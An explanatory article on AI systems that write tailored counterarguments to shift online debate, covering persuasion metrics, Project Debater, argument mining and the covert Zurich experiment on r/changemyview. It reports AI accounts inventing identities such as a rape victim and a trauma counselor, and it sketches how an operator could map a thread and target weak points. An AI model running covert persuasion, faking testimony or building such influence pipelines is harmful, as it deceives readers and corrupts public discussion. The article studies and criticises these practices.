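# AI systems that generate tailored counterarguments to steer an online debate

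## What these systems are and how persuasion is measured

An automated counterargument system is software that tries to move a group's opinion by posting arguments in an online discussion. It reads the discussion, writes arguments against chosen positions, and tailors them to the people who hold those positions. For example, an operator might give it a thread about rent control and instruct it to build opposition to a rent cap, and the system would post a series of replies. It differs from a chatbot that happens to disagree with its user because it aims to shift a group's opinion, and from a spam program that repeats one slogan because it responds to what participants write. Current systems run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes and answers in ordinary language.

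A counterargument is a reason against a claim that someone in the discussion has made. If a participant writes that a rent cap would keep poor families in their homes, a reply with evidence that landlords under a cap prefer richer tenants is a counterargument, but a reply that only calls the participant naive is not. Researchers call the person whose opinion a message or conversation aims to change the persuadee. In a forum, the persuadee may be someone who reads the exchange but never posts, rather than the person who receives the reply.

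### Private opinion and visible consensus

"The opinion of the group" can mean private opinion or visible consensus. Private opinion is what participants or readers believe, which researchers usually measure with a survey. Visible consensus is the balance of views a reader sees in the thread. Suppose ten people are discussing the rent cap, six for it and four against, and an operator adds five accounts that argue against it. A newcomer now sees nine voices against and six for, so the visible majority has gone from 60% in favor to 60% opposed. Nobody has changed their mind, though, and a survey of the ten people would still find six for and four against. Conversely, if good replies convince two of the six supporters, who then say nothing, private opinion shifts to six to four against the cap while the visible consensus stays the same.

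Visible consensus can still influence private opinion, because people treat the views of others as evidence. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) use "synthetic consensus" to describe an illusion of majority agreement created by many seemingly independent voices. They warn that readers could adjust their own views toward it, but do not present this as a measured effect. A claim that software "shifted a debate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether someone counted posts or asked people what they thought.

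### From Project Debater to general language models

Software that argues is older than today's chatbots. According to *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), early research treated retrieving evidence, constructing arguments, working out which side a sentence supports, and grading an argument's quality as separate tasks. IBM's Project Debater, which began in 2012, combined them in one system that could hold a live debate with a person. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, describes it.

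Project Debater had four modules. The first searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence on the motion and sorted them by side. The second stored general arguments, written or edited by hand, that fit whole classes of debate. For example, the warning that a ban will create a black market can be used against many bans. The third handled rebuttal by listing in advance the claims the opponent might make, checking a transcript of the opponent's speech for them, and proposing responses to those that had come up. The fourth removed repetition, grouped the remaining material by theme, and placed it in a speech template.

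Slonim's team asked crowd workers, who did not know where each text came from, to rate opening speeches on 78 motions. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic method in the comparison, including a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. It scored significantly lower than expert human debaters. Rebuttal matters most for an online thread, but it made up only about 11% of the words in Project Debater's speeches. The system could also misjudge context, as when it brought up livestock in a debate about artificial insemination.

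Slonim and colleagues' view that a single neural model could not plausibly do the whole job soon became outdated. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) took speeches from the Project Debater evaluation and had general language models write their own opening speeches from a plain written instruction. Some developers still build specialized debating software, which now includes language models. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), five experienced debate coaches rated such a system's arguments 4.32 out of 5 for quality on average, against 3.65 for arguments by human authors, though the test compared only three arguments of each kind at a time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that general models now change more minds in text conversations than champion debaters do.

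In formal debates, Project Debater had to persuade the audience but was not expected to persuade its opponent. Slonim told the science journalist Pakinam Amer that free dialogue would need other abilities, because a speaker who keeps presenting people with evidence that they are wrong will probably make them defensive (*AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*). A reply in an online thread has to persuade both the opponent and an audience that may never respond.

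### Measuring a change of mind

At Project Debater's public debut in February 2019, the audience voted before and after a debate on whether preschool should receive subsidies, and the side that gained more votes won. In the first vote, 79% supported subsidies and 13% opposed them. Project Debater argued in favor, so it could win over at most 21% of the audience, while its human opponent, Harish Natarajan, could win over up to 87%. Natarajan won. The unequal starting point is one weakness of this kind of vote. Another is that nobody knows how the audience would have voted the second time without hearing the debate.

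Researchers compare the people who receive persuasion with a control group, which answers the same questions at the same points but receives none. Participants are assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, persuadees in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

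The basic result of such an experiment is a percentage-point effect: the difference in average agreement, on the 0 to 100 scale, between the people who met the persuader and the control group. With invented numbers:

| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the persuader | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Control group | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The effect is 50 − 42 = 8 percentage points, not 10, because the control group rose by 2 points without any persuasion, perhaps because people had thought about the question a little more by the second time. The groups started level, so comparing the changes (10 − 2) gives the same answer. If the control group had started at 43 and ended at 45, the final averages would differ by only 5 points, but the changes would still differ by 8. Researchers therefore often include the first answer in the statistical model that estimates the effect.

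The control group's task also affects what a study measures. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the control group received information cards that favored one side of the question, just as the AI did in the other groups. A difference between those groups shows what the conversation added to one-sided reading, which is a harder test than a comparison with small talk.

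A standard-deviation effect lets readers compare studies that use different scales. It is the change in opinion divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. If answers in the invented example have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 8-point change is an effect of 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations.

Neither number measures the share of people who switched sides. An average rises by 8 points whether everyone moves by 8 or one person in ten moves by 80. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report one result in several units. A single openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is about 12% of the scale's range. When they treated one of their survey questions, on a payment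 of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no ballot, the same conversation moved 21% of the vote. The ballot figure can be much larger because a small shift in opinion is enough to move a person from "neutral", which they counted as a no, to "support". Both figures are called percentage points, so a reader has to check which kind a headline uses.

Relative figures need to be read alongside absolute ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that a conversation with one model was 41% more persuasive than a written message from it, a difference of 2.94 percentage points. Together, these figures imply an effect of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation.

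In the Reddit community r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user whose view has changed gives the responsible comment a mark called a delta. The persuasive rate is the share of comments that earned a delta, and *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) uses it to report the results of a covert experiment in that forum. A delta can mark a partial change of view. The instructions to the models in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) allow for either a total shift or a substantial adjustment of the original stance, so a poster who keeps the main view but concedes an important exception may well award one.

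The delta is appealing because people award it in real arguments, without a researcher asking them to. But it doesn't show how much someone's view changed, it depends on how generous the poster is, and it leaves out readers who changed their minds without saying so. You also can't convert it into the survey measures, because a persuasive rate of 10% means only that one comment in ten earned a delta, and average opinion could have moved a lot or very little.

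### Persuasion, manipulation and the covert account

These measures show that opinions moved, but not how. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as having open goals, offering people facts and reasons, and succeeding only if the evidence withstands their scrutiny. They define manipulation as bypassing or weakening people's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

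*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "persuasion" for both rational and manipulative influence, while other writers use it only for the rational kind. Experimental results nearly always call for the broader sense. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that a person or AI system instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix honest and manipulative methods, and researchers cannot separate the effects of the two using the survey answer at the end.

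The line between persuasion and manipulation is also hard to draw in principle. One popular test is whether the influence bypasses rational thought. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) lists cases that this test gets wrong: peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without seeming to bypass reason, and people believe ordinary testimony without consciously reasoning about it, though it is hardly manipulation. Whether the persuader deliberately caused a false belief is a narrower question that is easier to answer, and answering it is enough for the case that matters most in online debate.

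A covert account is run by software or an organization but presents itself as an ordinary person. A sound argument against a rent cap has true premises and a valid conclusion, and anyone can check it, so on paper it is rational persuasion. If a covert account posts that argument with the opening words "As a tenant of twenty years", the argument is still sound, but the reader acquires a false belief about the speaker. This matters because forum readers reasonably give weight to a speaker's experience, which they cannot check. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examined 1,532 comments that covert AI accounts had posted on Reddit. The software adopted an identity in 42.9% of the comments and claimed authority from experience in 64.7%, but appealed to formal credentials in only 3.9%.

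An account can deceive readers even without an invented biography. Five accounts run by one operator look like five people who reached the same view separately, and Schroeder and colleagues note that a crowd's judgment is better than an expert's only when its members judge independently. The operator's goal is also hidden, so readers can't allow for it as they would if a landlords' association posted under its own name.

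Forum users often post under pseudonyms, which withhold only their names. Readers still assume, usually correctly, that a person is behind the account and speaking for himself or herself. A covert account makes that assumption false. A counterargument system does not have to be covert, since a clearly labeled bot could post the same replies. When an organized group conceals its effort to shape public opinion or public discussion, it is running an influence operation, whether people or software write the posts.

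### The working parts

A complete system first analyzes the thread to identify each participant's position, the reasons given for it, and the weaknesses in those reasons. It then chooses a claim to answer and drafts several replies. A judge model, which is a language model or scoring model that ranks the drafts by predicted persuasiveness, selects one. Developers can make the drafts more persuasive through the instructions they give the model and through post-training, which is further training of a finished model towards a particular behavior, here persuasion. The system then personalizes the argument using known or inferred information about the person it is meant to persuade. Finally, it posts the reply, processes the responses, and repeats these steps across as many participants and threads as it takes to shift the group's opinion.

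## The system tested on Reddit's r/changemyview

The best documented system to combine most of these parts posted on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. A team linked to the University of Zurich ran it on r/changemyview, a community of almost four million users, without telling the users or the volunteer moderators. The team described its method and results in a short preliminary paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which it later took offline. After the moderators made the experiment public, Reddit allowed them to release an archive of the software's comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed. Outsiders can therefore examine how the system worked and what it wrote, which is rarely possible with a covert operation.

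### How the forum works

Users of r/changemyview give reasons for the opinion they post, and every direct reply must dispute or question at least one part of the post. Replies further down the thread may agree with the poster or answer another commenter. The poster can give several deltas in one thread, to comments at any level.

The Zurich paper reproduces a thread in which the poster wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. One commenter objected that unequal pay would breed resentment among colleagues and push students toward the better-paid subjects. The poster gave this commenter a delta and thanked them for raising factors the poster had ignored. Another commenter earned a delta after some back-and-forth by arguing for higher pay for all teachers. The poster did not say in either case that the original proposal was wrong.

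The forum suits an automated system unusually well. The post identifies the person to persuade, their claim, and their reasons for it, so the software does not have to extract these from a tangled discussion. The delta also gives the researchers a public record of success.

### From post to reply

The system first used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, with web search to screen out new posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because at least one model in the system had training data that ended then. The system therefore never argued about recent news, which makes up much of the political discussion on other forums.

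The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the conditions by topic and readability score. In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the personalization condition, they also received a profile of the poster. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on comments that earned deltas before the experiment.

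The researchers built each profile by using another language model to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location, and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. They did not report how often these guesses were right.

Next, the system drafted 16 replies to each post. The generic and personalized drafts came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A judge model then chose one draft through a knockout tournament. This takes only 15 comparisons, but one bad judgment can eliminate the best draft. The experiment had no condition that posted a randomly chosen draft, so its results do not show how much the tournament helped.

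A researcher reviewed the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the team's accounts posted it. Because of this check, the team called its accounts semi-automated.

The system lacked some parts that an operator would need to shift a group's opinion. It worked from the post without analyzing the other comments. It also had no stage for answering the poster's response, and the archive contains 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads, almost exactly one per thread. Most importantly, it argued against whatever the poster believed. If one user had posted in favor of a rent cap and another against it, the system would have argued against both. The experiment tested whether AI can change individuals' minds and did not try to push the forum in any particular direction.

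### The results

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded the posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478, and calculated the persuasive rate for each condition:

| Source of the comments | Persuasive rate | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among active users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.18 | 0.13–0.25 | 99th | 98th |
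| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12–0.23 | 98th | 96th |
| Community aligned | 0.09 | 0.05–0.14 | 88th | 75th |
| Human commenters | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | | |

The confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well. For the percentiles, the researchers calculated a persuasive rate for each user who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. They counted a user in this group as an expert if the user had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

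The percentiles matter more than the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, because the human baseline averages everyone who replied, including people who rarely comment and put little effort into it. The generic and personalized replies did better than even most experts, all but a few.

The experiment provides almost no evidence that personalization helped. If the three conditions were about equal in size, each had roughly 160 posts, and the gap between the personalized and generic replies was about two deltas. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in either direction.

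Replies from the model fine-tuned to imitate successful human comments earned deltas about half as often as replies in the other two conditions. This condition also relied on GPT-4o alone, while the other two drew on three models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of a narrower choice of drafts.

### How far the comparison with humans holds

Random assignment allows a fair comparison among the three AI conditions, but not between AI and human commenters, who chose which posts to answer, when to answer them, and how much effort to spend. The researchers found that the AI advantage remained after they adjusted for how soon a comment appeared, and that it was consistent across topics and readability levels. They did not report an adjustment for length or effort. The median AI comment in the archive was 226 words long, and each comment that went through the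 full process had been chosen over 15 other drafts. The human baseline included every direct reply, however hasty. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to an AI or a human persuader.

One counting rule favored the humans. The researchers credited a direct human reply with a delta if the poster awarded one anywhere in the conversation below it, even though a later comment may have persuaded the poster. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* uses a stricter rule, keeping only posts in which a direct reply itself earned a delta, so that the delta reflects a single argument.

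The deleted posts are a more serious problem because they made up 55% of the sample. If posters who lose interest in a discussion tend to delete it, the surviving posts would come from unusually attentive people, who probably give more deltas, and the published rates would be too high. Assuming conditions of equal size, the published rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts, or about 15%. If none of the 583 deleted posts had produced a delta, the overall rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061, or 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human baseline, so deletion could account for much of the gap but probably not all of it.

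Another count suggests the analyzed posts were unusually favorable. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments in total and received 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. If about 70 of those deltas went to the 478 analyzed comments, the other 1,300 or so received the remaining 67, a rate of about 5%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the larger total may include follow-up comments and posts outside the experiment. Still, a reader who saw only the 18% figure would probably expect far more than 137 deltas.

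The deltas are hard to interpret. People come to r/changemyview to have their views challenged, so they are easier to persuade than people defending a position elsewhere. A delta is also a public courtesy that is easy to give, rewards a stranger's effort, and shows the community that the poster is open-minded. The researchers did not survey posters privately or ask them weeks later whether they still held the new view. Courtesy affects the human baseline too, so it can explain the AI advantage only if the AI comments attracted more of it. They may well have, because a poster might find it awkward to give nothing to someone who has just described being sexually assaulted.

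The software often invented such experiences. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the comments adopted an identity. If the personalization condition produced about a third of the comments, it cannot account for all of these identities, although The Decoder suggested that they were part of it. The archive does not record which condition each comment came from, so nobody can use it to calculate how often honest comments persuaded people in each condition. Some of the AI advantage may come from false testimony, which a truthful human commenter could not have matched, rather than from better argument.

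The comments differed from human ones in other ways. Jaidka and Ahmed found disagreement or correction in 93.3% of them and some concession or partial agreement in 72.6%, so many must have conceded a point while attacking the main claim. They also found that 74.8% referred to outside sources, such as laws or research, whereas earlier studies had found that most human counterarguments on the forum made no claim to authority of any kind. The comparison is loose, because the human comments came from other threads and a language model did the labeling. Some categories were also broad. A comment that merely mentioned teenagers in a discussion of mental health counted as targeting the other person's identity, so the figure of 46.1% for identity targeting overstates how often the software addressed something personal about the poster.

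The researchers measured only the original poster's response, which is the largest gap in the evidence for a system meant to move a group. Other users evidently liked the comments, since the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. But people can upvote a comment because they already agree with it, so karma doesn't show whether the comments changed readers' opinions. Some users also asked how the researchers knew that the posters were people rather than other bots.

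The experiment shows that language models available in 2024 could win public concessions from posters who had asked to be challenged, probably more often than most regular commenters did. It is unclear how much of that success depended on lying, or whether anyone besides the posters changed their mind.

### The dispute

The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, and on April 26 they told the community about the experiment in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They wrote that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and bots, and that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They asked for an apology and for the research not to be published.

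Much of the anger was about the invented identities. The moderators found accounts posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counselor specializing in abuse. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes other personas, including a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers said they had manually checked every comment for harm before posting it, which would mean they saw these claims and approved them.

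The profiling drew further objections. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* revealed that the researchers had falsely told the profiling model, in its instructions, that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. According to The Decoder, the moderators also argued that the team had added personalization without a new ethics review.

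Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the researchers' defense that users of the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The argument about disclosure has some merit, since people who know they are talking to software may respond differently. But the team could have consulted the moderators, who could have kept the secret and who told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them beforehand. Users who ask for counterarguments also haven't consented to false testimony. The team could have forbidden its models to invent biographies and still learned whether their arguments persuaded people.

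The moderators contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's persuasion tests, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's data and deceived nobody. Such tests can compare AI arguments with human ones, but they cannot measure whether the original poster changes their mind in a live discussion. A live experiment can, though that does not justify how this team ran it.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explained when researchers may study people without their consent. The study must carry no more risk than daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the expected knowledge must justify waiving consent. The researchers must also inform participants as soon as possible afterward and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher working in a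 school asks its administration for permission. Hurst thought the trauma therapist persona probably made the study too risky to meet the first condition, although an ethics committee might not have foreseen that the AI would adopt it.

The university's role remains confusing. According to the preliminary paper, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not comply with the rules. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee reviewed the project in April 2024 as one of four studies, and the university said that the lead researcher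 left that September, before the experiment began. The university therefore placed responsibility with the researchers. Yet its ethics commission had investigated when the moderators complained, formally warned the principal investigator, and judged the risks minimal and the findings too valuable to suppress.

Other researchers were far harsher. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that the study was low-risk, and Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if users no longer trusted that they were talking to people. In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called the study the worst ethics violation in internet research she had seen.

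Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit also banned the accounts. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program* raises the question of why the company waited until the moderators complained, if it could detect the accounts during the study. According to the researchers, no forum user had ever said they suspected the accounts' comments came from AI.

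Within days of the announcement, the researchers decided not to publish their results. They had first defended the study but later apologized in full, Swissinfo reported, and expressed regret for the discomfort it may have caused. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025), in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, urged review boards and journals to be more vigilant and warned that companies were probably running many similar experiments with even less oversight. The university also opened an internal investigation. As of December 2026, neither the university nor Reddit appears to have announced the outcome of the investigation or the legal demands.

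## Reading a discussion: positions, arguments and weak points

The Zurich system wrote its replies without analyzing the other comments in the thread. To move a whole group, software also has to work out who is arguing with whom, which side each person takes, what reasons they give, and how many of them share a reason. It can do this in four steps:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reply structure | Every comment, with a record of which comment it answers | A tree with the original post at the root |
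| Stance detection | A comment, a target such as "close Mill Street to cars", and the earlier conversation | For, against or neutral |
| Argument mining | The text of a comment | Its claims and reasons, and the links of support or attack between them |
| Clustering | The claims and reasons from all comments | Groups that make the same point |

Researchers once did most of this by hand. Reed, in *Here's how AI can make you better at winning arguments*, describes maps of debates on the BBC radio program *Moral Maze*, each with thousands of utterances and thousands of links between them. Trained analysts needed hours to analyze a few minutes of talk. Language models have made labeling very cheap. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, paid $3.92 to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 judge the stance of 2,584 comments, or about 0.15 cents each.

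### Who replies to whom, and on which side

Platforms record which comment answers which, so software can build the reply tree without understanding language. *TruthStance* (Ameen, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used this method to rebuild 24,352 threads with 523,360 comments from the social network Truth Social. The main flaw is that a tree gives each comment only one parent, so a comment that answers three people at once appears to answer only one.

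Stance detection decides whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a target. This is harder in a discussion because the same words can support either side. In a debate about closing a street, "Exactly, well said" supports the closure when it follows a supporter's comment and opposes it when it follows an opponent's. Ameen and colleagues therefore asked models only whether each comment agreed with the one directly above it. Software can then follow the replies up the thread and combine the answers, so that someone who disagrees with an opponent of the closure counts as a supporter.

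The best model in their test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same label as the human annotators for 83.6% of comments. Mistakes accumulate on the way up the tree, and if they were independent, the software would get every label right in a chain of three only 58% of the time (0.836³), although two mistakes sometimes cancel out. A neutral comment breaks the chain, so the researchers left out everything below one. Neutral comments made up 16% of direct replies but 79% of replies six or more levels down. The rule can also give the wrong position when every label is correct. A shopkeeper who opposes the closure may still tell a fellow opponent that the accident argument is wrong, and the software would count the shopkeeper as a supporter.

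A model can instead read the whole conversation and classify each comment's stance on the target directly. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 this way, it correctly classified 78.5% of single English texts and 74.7% of comments in Chinese conversations. Of its 655 mistakes on the conversations, only 35 confused support with opposition. The other 620 involved the neutral label, so the model usually identified the direction of an opinion correctly but often misjudged whether a comment expressed one. Jev, a specialized model that cost about a fiftieth as much, confused the two sides in 373 comments, or one in seven. An operator who used Jev to save money would regularly send counterarguments to people who already agreed with the campaign. Li and colleagues had switched off step-by-step reasoning in the general models, which may have lowered those models' scores.

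A model has more trouble identifying someone's stance on a full claim than on a topic, and a counterargument system mostly has to deal with claims. Researchers often measure performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases of a label or applies the label wrongly. Averaged over the three stance labels, GPT-5.6 scored 0.78 when the target was a noun phrase, such as "car-free streets", and 0.71 when it was a full claim, such as "car-free streets are safer".

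Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, found a similar difficulty with texts that take no side. GPT-5.2 correctly sorted 91.9% of arguments from debate websites, where every item is for or against something, but only 78.0% in a collection that also contained sentences that were not arguments. Models had trouble with implied criticism, such as "Sure, and the traffic will simply vanish." They also changed their answers when the researchers reworded the instructions. Taking a vote across several wordings typically improved results by 2 to 8 percentage points. Wording can have a much larger effect. In Ameen and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o3 fell from 72% to 42% accuracy on stance when worked examples replaced an instruction to reason step by step.

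A stance map shows the visible consensus but not private opinion. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) sorted 798 Reddit posts about data centers and found 31% against, 12% in favor and 57% with no stance. Posts against data centers also drew more upvotes and comments, which probably made the opposition even more visible.

### Claims, reasons and repeated points

Argument mining identifies the claims and reasons within a comment. Suppose someone writes, "Close it. Mill Street had eleven crashes last year, and the shops did fine during the trial." The software should mark "close it" as the claim and the other two statements as reasons for it. It should also link the remark about shops, as a counterargument, to an earlier comment that predicted they would go bankrupt.

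Accuracy depends heavily on how much detail the task requires. In Ameen and colleagues' test, models scored about 0.82 at detecting whether a post contained an argument. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models on a wide range of older tests, and GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, averaged 0.60 on the argument mining tests. It scored only 0.21 at marking exactly where the arguments in web texts begin and end.

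That last figure makes the software look worse than it is, because the test counts a passage as correct only if it matches the human annotation word for word. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) also reports low overlap with human-marked passages, largely because its model does not select them by strict criteria. A reply can still work if a passage's boundary is a few words off, but a wrong link does more damage. If the software links the remark about shops to road safety, the system will rebut a point nobody made. According to *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), fine-tuned language models now do best on the standard collections, but it is hard to trace why a model produced a particular link.

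Clustering then groups comments that make the same point. "Children can cross safely" and "there were fewer crashes" might be one argument about safety or two separate ones. In the closest test in *ArgBench*, models rate how similar two arguments are on a four-level scale. GPT-4.1 scored 0.44, and the best model trained on the task scored 0.64. Choosing among four levels is harder than deciding whether two comments belong together, so these scores may understate how well models cluster. A single reply will leave a point unanswered if the software has merged two different ones, and splitting one point into several will make a popular objection look like a handful of rare ones. Pietroń and colleagues add that methods that learn from few labeled examples favor frequently repeated arguments and can miss minority opinions altogether.

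### Which arguments stand

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to calculate which arguments in such a map survive. His argumentation framework is a pair (*Args*, *R*), where *Args* is a set of arguments and *R*, the attack relation, lists which arguments attack which. The calculation does not use the arguments' content. A set of arguments *defends* an argument if each of that argument's attackers is attacked by at least one member of the set.

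The grounded extension is the most cautious set of arguments to accept on this basis. One can find it in a finite thread by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adding every argument that the accepted set defends until the set stops growing.

Take an invented thread about closing a street to cars:

- A: "Closing the street will mean fewer accidents."
- B, against A: "The accidents will just move to the next street."
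- C, against B: "During the trial, they fell in both streets."

Nothing attacks C, so it goes in first. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker, so C defends A and A goes in too. Now a fourth person attacks C:

- D: "The trial ran in a quiet month."

| Round | Accepted before D | Accepted after D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D |
| 2 | A, C | B, D |
| 3 | A, C (no change) | B, D (no change) |

A single comment, D, has reversed the result. A now falls, although D never mentions it. B stands again only because the one argument against it has fallen, even though nobody has offered any evidence that accidents move to the next street.

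Suppose a fifth person replies with argument E, that the month was as busy as any other, and D's author insists that it wasn't. D and E now attack each other. Every argument in the thread has an attacker, so the method accepts none in the first round and the grounded extension is empty. People in forums often contradict each other flatly, and the method is of little use when they do.

An operator who opposes the closure could still learn from the map that the safety case depends on C, and that one good objection to C would defeat it. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) combines the two stages, using language models to extract arguments and formal logic to reason about the debate. In any such system, mistakes in the earlier steps carry over into the conclusions. D criticizes C only by implication, without mentioning accidents, and models tend to miss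 criticism of this kind. If the model missed the link from D to C, the software would report that A still stands.

Even a correct map doesn't predict what a reader will believe. In Dung's framework an attack either exists or doesn't, whereas a reader may think that running the trial in a quiet month weakens its evidence only a little. Readers also have reasons that never appear in the thread. Someone who wants the closure for cleaner air still has that reason if A is defeated, and someone who has seen a child hit by a car on that street will probably not care which month the trial ran in. Changes of mind also come in degrees. *Change My View?* (2026) separates full reversals from revised positions and concessions that the other side has a point, while an argument is either in the grounded extension or not.

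### Finding the weak point

Past arguments may help show which part of a post to attack when logic doesn't settle it. For *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments* (2020), Jo, Bang and colleagues collected r/changemyview posts from 2014 to 2019 and marked the sentences that commenters had quoted to challenge them. A sentence counted as successfully attacked if the challenge, or the conversation below it, won a delta.

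The researchers read 156 attacks to see what the challengers objected to. In 19%, the challenger accepted the sentence under attack but said it didn't support the main claim. In 18%, the objection was that the sentence left out cases that pointed the other way, and in 17%, that it had exceptions. Challengers called the sentence false in only 12% of the attacks. Fact-checking a post would therefore miss most of the weak points that people attack.

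Challengers also tended to pick the wrong sentences. They attacked negative and emotionally intense statements more often, but those attacks succeeded no more often, or slightly less often. Attacks on expressions of confusion were more likely to succeed. Sentences that cited a source had about half the usual odds of being attacked, yet attacks on them had 17% higher odds of success. Jo and colleagues suggest that people reconsider when they lose a fact they had relied on. Alternatively, skilled challengers may be more willing to take on evidence and would have won more deltas anyway. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate skill from choice of target.

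They then had a small language model choose the most promising sentence to attack in each post. Its first choice matched a sentence that a successful challenger had attacked in 28% of cases, compared with 19% for a random choice. The model did no better than three undergraduates without special knowledge of the topics, who also scored 28%. These figures probably understate how useful the choices were, since a sentence that nobody quoted might have worked just as well.

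### Whether a view is open to change

An operator would also want to know which people are worth answering. Research on this question began with *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), which studied more than 20,000 r/changemyview discussions from 2013 to 2015. Even on this forum for people who say they may be wrong, about 70% of posters in active discussions gave no delta, the mark awarded to a reply that changes someone's view.

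Tan and colleagues tried to predict from a post alone whether its author would change their mind. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen post whose author changed their mind above a randomly chosen post whose author didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and their best model reached 0.54. Human annotators who saw two posts and had to pick the one whose author had changed their mind did no better than chance.

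The weak signals that Tan and colleagues found make intuitive sense. Posters who wrote "I" tended to be more open than those who wrote "we", and those who used calm language tended to be more open than those who used heated language. Words such as "anyone", "nothing" and "certain" were associated with resistance, while "help" and "please" were associated with openness. These differences are too small to reveal much about any one person. They might be larger on an ordinary forum, where some participants have no intention of reconsidering, but the study's data cannot show that.

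Choosing between replies was easier. The researchers paired each reply that won a delta with the most similarly worded reply in the same thread that did not win one. A model that compared the wording of the reply and the post picked the winner 65.1% of the time, while choosing the longer reply was right about 60% of the time. Winning replies tended to use different content words from the post, which suggests they brought in something new.

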